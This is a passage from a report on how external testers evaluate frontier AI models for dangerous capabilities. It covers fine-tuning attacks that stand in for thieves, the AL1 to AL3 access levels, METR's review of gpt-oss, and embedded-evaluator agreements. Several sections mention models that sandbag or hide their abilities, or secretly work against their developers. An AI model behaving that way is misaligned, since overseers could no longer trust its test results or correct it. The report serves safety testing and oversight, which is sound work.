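| Threshold already conceded | 1% | 0% | $0 | $5 million |
| Model far below the threshold | 1% | 2% | $1 million | $5.4 million |
| Company plans to publish the weights | 50% | 20% | $500 million | $9 million |

A half-hearted test costs less, but it is also less likely to find the danger. If the testers had only a 5% chance of finding it, the chance of changing the safeguards would fall from 20% to 2%, and the expected benefit from $10 million to $1 million. The company might also be reassured by the low score and end up worse off than if it had not tested at all.

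The calculation so far leaves out abilities that a better prompt could bring out. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the test uncovers one and leads to better safeguards, and a 10% chance that a malicious customer would otherwise have found it. With the same $5 billion at stake, that adds another $5 million to the test's benefit. The extra cost is small, since the testers are already fine-tuning the model and the company would rarely have to pay for more safeguards.

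The size of the harm matters more than any of the costs. If the safeguards would avoid $500 billion of harm, as they might in a severe epidemic, the first test in the table would still have a benefit of $10 million even if the chance of access were only 0.01%. Nobody can estimate such a small chance reliably. So for the worst dangers, a company can't justify skipping the test just by saying that theft is unlikely. It needs a stronger reason, such as having already adopted the safeguards or good evidence that the model is far below the threshold.

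The company pays for the test and the delay, but most of the harm would fall on other people. If the company expected to bear only a tenth of the harm, the first test would be worth $1 million to it and cost $9 million, so it would skip a test that was worth doing for society.

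## What external testers need under each assumption

A company that would skip a worthwhile fine-tuning test because most of the harm would fall on other people should not be the only one deciding whether to run it. External testers, such as government institutes and non-profits, can run their own tests or check the company's. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the purpose of external testing as confirming safety claims or adding evidence to them, and guarding against blind spots.

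External testers can test only what the company lets them use. If they get the ordinary chatbot for a week, they will be testing the model as deployed, even if they set out to learn what someone who stole the model could do with it.

### Matching the access to the attacker

Testers who stand in for an attacker need to be able to do what that attacker could do.

| Assumed attacker | Access the testers need | What they can't claim without it |
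|---|---|---|
| An ordinary customer | The released system, with its safeguards running | That the safeguards hold |
| A customer who fine-tunes | The fine-tuning interface as sold, with its checks running | That customers can't retrain the model past a threshold |
| Someone who steals the weights | A helpful-only version, unfiltered fine-tuning, computing power, and time to train and retest | That the model stays below a threshold in a thief's hands |
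| Someone who downloads published weights | The same, for the exact version the company will publish | That the weights are safe to publish |

The last column applies only to reassuring results. If testers with only a customer account got Larch to answer 61 of the 100 virology questions, the model would be over its threshold of 60, and their limited access wouldn't matter. If they got it to answer only 14, they would have learned very little about what someone with more access could do.

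Tests of ordinary use need the whole system because a customer has to get past the refusals and filters without being banned. Testers with only the bare model could find out what it can do, but not whether a customer could get it to do so. Testers need the system before its release if their results are to affect the release. They may also need permission to send more requests than a customer could. Jacob Charnock and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limits on requests can leave testers with too few results for reliable statistics. A helpful-only version is also useful because it can show what a customer could get from the model if somebody later finds a jailbreak that the testers missed.

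Testers of a fine-tuning interface need the same version customers buy, including the data screening. The company's reviewers should not know which accounts belong to testers, because they might examine those accounts more closely. The company has to give permission in advance, because the testers will upload data its rules forbid. It should also let them open a new account after a ban, as a determined customer would try to do.

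Testers who stand in for a thief need the most access. They could train away the released model's refusals themselves, which takes little compute. But a helpful-only version saves time and makes a low score easier to interpret, because the testers don't have to wonder whether some refusals survived. They also need unfiltered fine-tuning, because a thief would face no filter. Without it, they could report Larch's score of 48 but would miss the 66, so they could claim only that Larch stays below the threshold for a thief who removes its refusals and does nothing else.

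Permission to fine-tune a model may not include reinforcement learning. Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third Party Research* (2023) lists supervised fine-tuning and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning as separate kinds of access. Testers limited to supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on worked examples, can get stuck when the model is better at the task than they are, so they also need reinforcement learning, which trains it with rewards.

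Testers' computing power limits which attackers they can draw conclusions about. OpenAI's gpt-oss study assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget. Testers with $50,000 might still find the danger, but if they found nothing, they would learn little about what an attacker with 20 times as much money could do.

Testers need time for several training runs because a single run rarely reveals a model's full capability. Suppose they have 20 business days. If assembling virology examples takes eight days and each round of training, testing and studying the model's mistakes takes four, they can complete three rounds. With only five days, they would still be assembling the examples unless they had prepared them beforehand.

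Before publication, testers also need the version the company will release, which may differ from the one it first launched, as it did with Muse Spark.

Whether testers treat fine-tuning as essential matters when they negotiate access, because a company short of time is likely to drop training on similar tasks first, which Stein-Perlman's 2024 list called a bonus. The reader who thought this training essential disagreed with Stein-Perlman less than it seems, since Stein-Perlman also counted fine-tuning in general among the core techniques that a developer basically has to use. Testers can reasonably treat training on similar tasks as a bonus if they assume an ordinary customer, but it is essential if they assume a thief. For tests that assume theft, the same reader proposed a fair rule that the company may make the model harder to retrain beforehand but may not restrict how testers try to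 undo that protection.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a common vocabulary for what companies give outside testers. They distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for testing, and they divide model access into three levels.

With black-box access, testers send requests and read the outputs. This access can include a helpful-only version of the model, its raw chain of thought, and the ability to switch filters off. A test with every filter off is still a black-box test, because switching off filters doesn't change the model itself.

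Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and some ways to alter it. It includes log-probabilities, which show how likely each possible next token was under the model, and unfiltered fine-tuning on the testers' own data.

White-box access lets testers see and change the signals passing through the network. They can also fine-tune the model with a custom loss function, the formula used in training to calculate how wrong an output is. This function could penalise the internal activity that usually comes before a refusal, as well as the refusal itself.

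Charnock and colleagues then combine the three aspects into access levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions | Minimal, such as which dual-use topics were in the training data | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Adds unfiltered fine-tuning and log-probabilities | Substantial, such as how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
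| AL3 | Adds full access to internals and custom loss functions | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

The levels are meant to make the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice more specific. The code asks developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues believe AL1 matches what the code calls best practice, AL2 matches the state of the art, and AL3 goes beyond it, though they acknowledge that other readings are possible.

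A tester with AL1 could obtain Larch's 48 but would need AL2 to obtain the 66. A thief with the weights would have all the model access in AL3, so even a tester with AL2 has fewer options than a thief with the same money and skill. The difference may be small for a model that responds well to ordinary training. It could be larger for one that hides its abilities, and Charnock and colleagues mention custom loss functions as a way to lower the risk of undetected sandbagging.

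They say in a footnote that fine-tuning access is "especially valuable" for evaluating models that users can modify, such as open-weight models and closed models with a fine-tuning interface, like GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud. They also report that the AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes a standard for outside testing, recommends fine-tuning access when users can fine-tune the model. This advice covers published weights and customer fine-tuning but not theft. It would not apply to a closed model with no fine-tuning interface, even if a foreign state wanted to steal the weights.

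Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for even larger jumps or for cases where the decision to release depends on the result. The size of the jump is a sensible guide to how dangerous a model might be, but not to who can retrain it. If a company opens a fine-tuning interface for a year-old model, there is no jump in capability, but testers now need to try that interface. It would be safer to decide which attackers to test for first, and then give testers the access that requires.

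A company doesn't have to grant everything in a level. AL2 includes both fine-tuning and log-probabilities, but a worst-case test needs fine-tuning much more. Outsiders can analyse log-probabilities to work out parts of a model's architecture, so a company worried about its trade secrets could withhold them and still allow fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues accept such mixtures and think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, but they warn that one kind of access can't fully replace another. A complete set of documents, for example, would not make up for being unable to retrain the model.

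### Four ways to arrange the test

None of the four main arrangements for a fine-tuning test requires the company to send its weights to anyone.

| Arrangement | Independence | Cost | Exposure of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer fine-tunes and outsiders review | Low, because outsiders judge work they didn't do | Low | None beyond the developer's own test |
| The developer trains to the testers' specification | Medium, because testers choose the data and score the result but don't run the training | Moderate, mostly the developer's staff time | None beyond the developer's own test |
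| Testers train through a restricted service | High, if the service leaves their data unfiltered | High to build, lower for each later test | Low, because the weights stay on the developer's servers |
| Testers work on the developer's premises | Depends on the contract | High every time | Depends on which systems they can reach |

A review is often enough when the developer reports finding a danger, since few people will suspect a company of exaggerating its own product's dangers. The other arrangements are more valuable when the developer says its model stayed below a threshold, because that result saves it money.

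### METR's review of the gpt-oss test

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside reviewers can help confirm that a developer's methods measure the right capabilities and can attest that the findings are robust. METR did this kind of review for gpt-oss before OpenAI published the weights.

OpenAI gave METR and other reviewers an early draft of its paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The preliminary results and transcripts came from o4-mini, a closed model on which OpenAI had tried out its method. The reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers and sent recommendations, which OpenAI considered when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss. This let the reviewers help improve the test, which was more useful than criticising it after the release.

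OpenAI limited METR's recommendations to those that concerned catastrophic risk and either improved elicitation or added an evaluation. OpenAI also had to be able to carry out each one within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. This deadline applied to OpenAI's follow-up work, not METR's reading time, so a proposal to spend three months collecting unpublished laboratory notes from virologists would have been out of scope, however much it might have raised the score.

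METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, the test of finding errors in laboratory procedures. It was the only one of four biology evaluations on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so METR thought it might be especially important in deciding whether a model counted as "High". METR asked for checks on the test. An earlier version had overestimated how well models did, and OpenAI reran every model on a corrected one. METR also asked for training data more like the test, and OpenAI added the procedures into which another model had inserted errors. The review thus made the attack on gpt-oss stronger, which should be a reviewer's aim in a worst-case test.

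OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR counted eight as implemented and one as partly addressed, which may explain the difference. OpenAI implemented five of METR's seven on elicitation but only two of the six on additional evaluations.

In the partly addressed recommendation, which was one of the urgent ones, METR had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as "High". OpenAI replied that it made such decisions through a holistic process, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them. METR could judge how hard OpenAI had tried to raise the score, but without the thresholds it could not check whether the resulting score was low enough.

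METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights, and OpenAI did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the one in the study. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights. This could give attackers a better starting point even if the start-up meant no harm.

A nondisclosure agreement let OpenAI review and approve METR's account before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. METR worked from documents, transcripts and a meeting and did not itself train gpt-oss, so anyone who relies on its review has to trust that OpenAI ran the experiments as described.

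### Letting outsiders direct the training

Testers get more control if the developer trains the model to their specification. They send the data and instructions, the developer runs the training, and they test the finished model remotely. They still have to trust the developer to follow the instructions, but they could partly check this by mixing in a few hundred harmless examples about an invented enzyme and later asking the model about it. If the model can't answer, the developer probably left out some of the data. The check wouldn't detect whether the developer chose settings that made the rest of the training less effective. The developer also sees the testers' data, and training later models on it could make the testers' questions useless for testing those models.

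With a restricted service, testers run the training themselves while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Bucknall and Trager made recommendations for "research APIs", which would give outside researchers deeper access than customers get. Tinker, a training service from the AI company Thinking Machines, suggests that this is practical. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* argues that people with such an interface could do most of the machine learning research that frontier companies do, without direct access to the weights. Earlier training services had seemed too inflexible for researchers to choose willingly.

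If a developer's own staff used such a service, the company could save money by giving external testers accounts on it instead of building something for them alone. Fewer employees would also have direct access to the weights, which would reduce the risk of insider theft.

Testers on the developer's premises can see things no remote service would show them, such as how the company chose its training data or which internal tests it left out of a report. But the company can still control what they publish. In November 2026, METR published its first assessment from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR reports that Anthropic let it share its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential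 information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers know the evidence exists but have to take METR's word for what it shows.

Commercial ties can also weaken on-site testing. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

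A restricted service with unfiltered fine-tuning is probably the best of the four options for testing a claim that a stolen model would stay below a threshold. Testers can look for the worst case themselves without the weights being put on another set of machines. They could also work on-site to check whether the version on the service is the company's most capable one.

Giving outsiders this access could itself cause a leak. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to plan an attack, and a thief could steal the testers' training data or their notes on getting past the safeguards. Governments and researchers have worked on this problem separately. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence institute RUSI, is one example. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use,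 including staff screening, accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything a visitor does, and nondisclosure agreements. The developer can also delete the fine-tuned model when the test ends. If the developer would have run the same test itself, the dangerous model would have existed anyway, and the added risk comes from the extra people and the material they keep. That risk is a good reason not to send the weights to a small non-profit's office, but a weak reason to refuse to let its staff train the model on the developer's servers.

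### What testers received in 2025 and 2026

External testers in 2025 mostly had black-box access and little time. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they wrote in January 2026, no frontier company appeared to have given outsiders more than the 20 business days specified in the EU code, and external evaluators had not tried white-box access on a closed model.

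OpenAI and Anthropic gave government institutes in the UK and US deeper access to their safeguards. The institutes received several versions of the companies' filters to attack, and were told how the safeguards worked and which weaknesses the companies already knew about. This helps testers judge whether customers can get past the filters, but it doesn't show what the model could do after retraining. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2023 OpenAI publication as a precedent for giving outsiders fine-tuning access.

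Access to unreleased models improved in early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. METR was studying whether AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes. The models were more advanced than any available to customers, but METR still had only black-box access.

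Two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

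In September, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release miss risks that arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Such tests would also come too late if someone stole the weights before release.

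Anthropic has gone further in carrying out the promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

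OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. It says that, depending on what an evaluation needs, they receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including model checkpoints, source code and training data, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. The terms differ considerably:

- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can sample versions of the model from that run, read records of the training and carry out "elicitation experiments".
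- **Apollo Research** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI will provide tools and computing power.
- **Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to a handful of models.
- **Goodfire**, which studies how models work internally, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs.

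Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

Testers have at least gained time. Transluce had six weeks (about 30 business days) and Apollo had four months (more than 80), compared with less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longer periods would be enough to prepare data and train a model several times, if testers were allowed to train it.

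Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have said publicly whether its embedded evaluators may fine-tune its models. METR's position at Anthropic is the most promising. If Anthropic's risk assessment teams can fine-tune its models, METR's roughly equivalent access should let it do so too. METR wouldn't need to know the architecture if it worked through an internal training service. At OpenAI, the phrase "elicitation experiments" could cover fine-tuning, but OpenAI's description of METR's access mentions only sampling from the models. In October, METR had said that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI described the agreed scope as "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

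Most of these evaluators are also studying a different danger, which is that a model might deceive or disobey its developer. A worst-case test measures what a criminal or a foreign state could do with the model. Fine-tuning would still help these evaluators, because a model that works against its developer might also sandbag (deliberately underperform on tests), and the UK institute's experiments suggest that fine-tuning is one of the better ways to undo sandbagging.

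The evaluator working most directly on biological weapons has much narrower access. SecureBio, which had helped test the fine-tuned gpt-oss, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Reuters reports that it is in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio can therefore judge whether Anthropic's reasoning is sound, but it probably can't retrain a Claude model to check whether the conclusion still holds. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the review.

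The agreements at least give the public some chance of learning which requests the companies refuse. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks and says it will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. If OpenAI refuses a request to fine-tune a model, the refusal should appear in Transluce's report.
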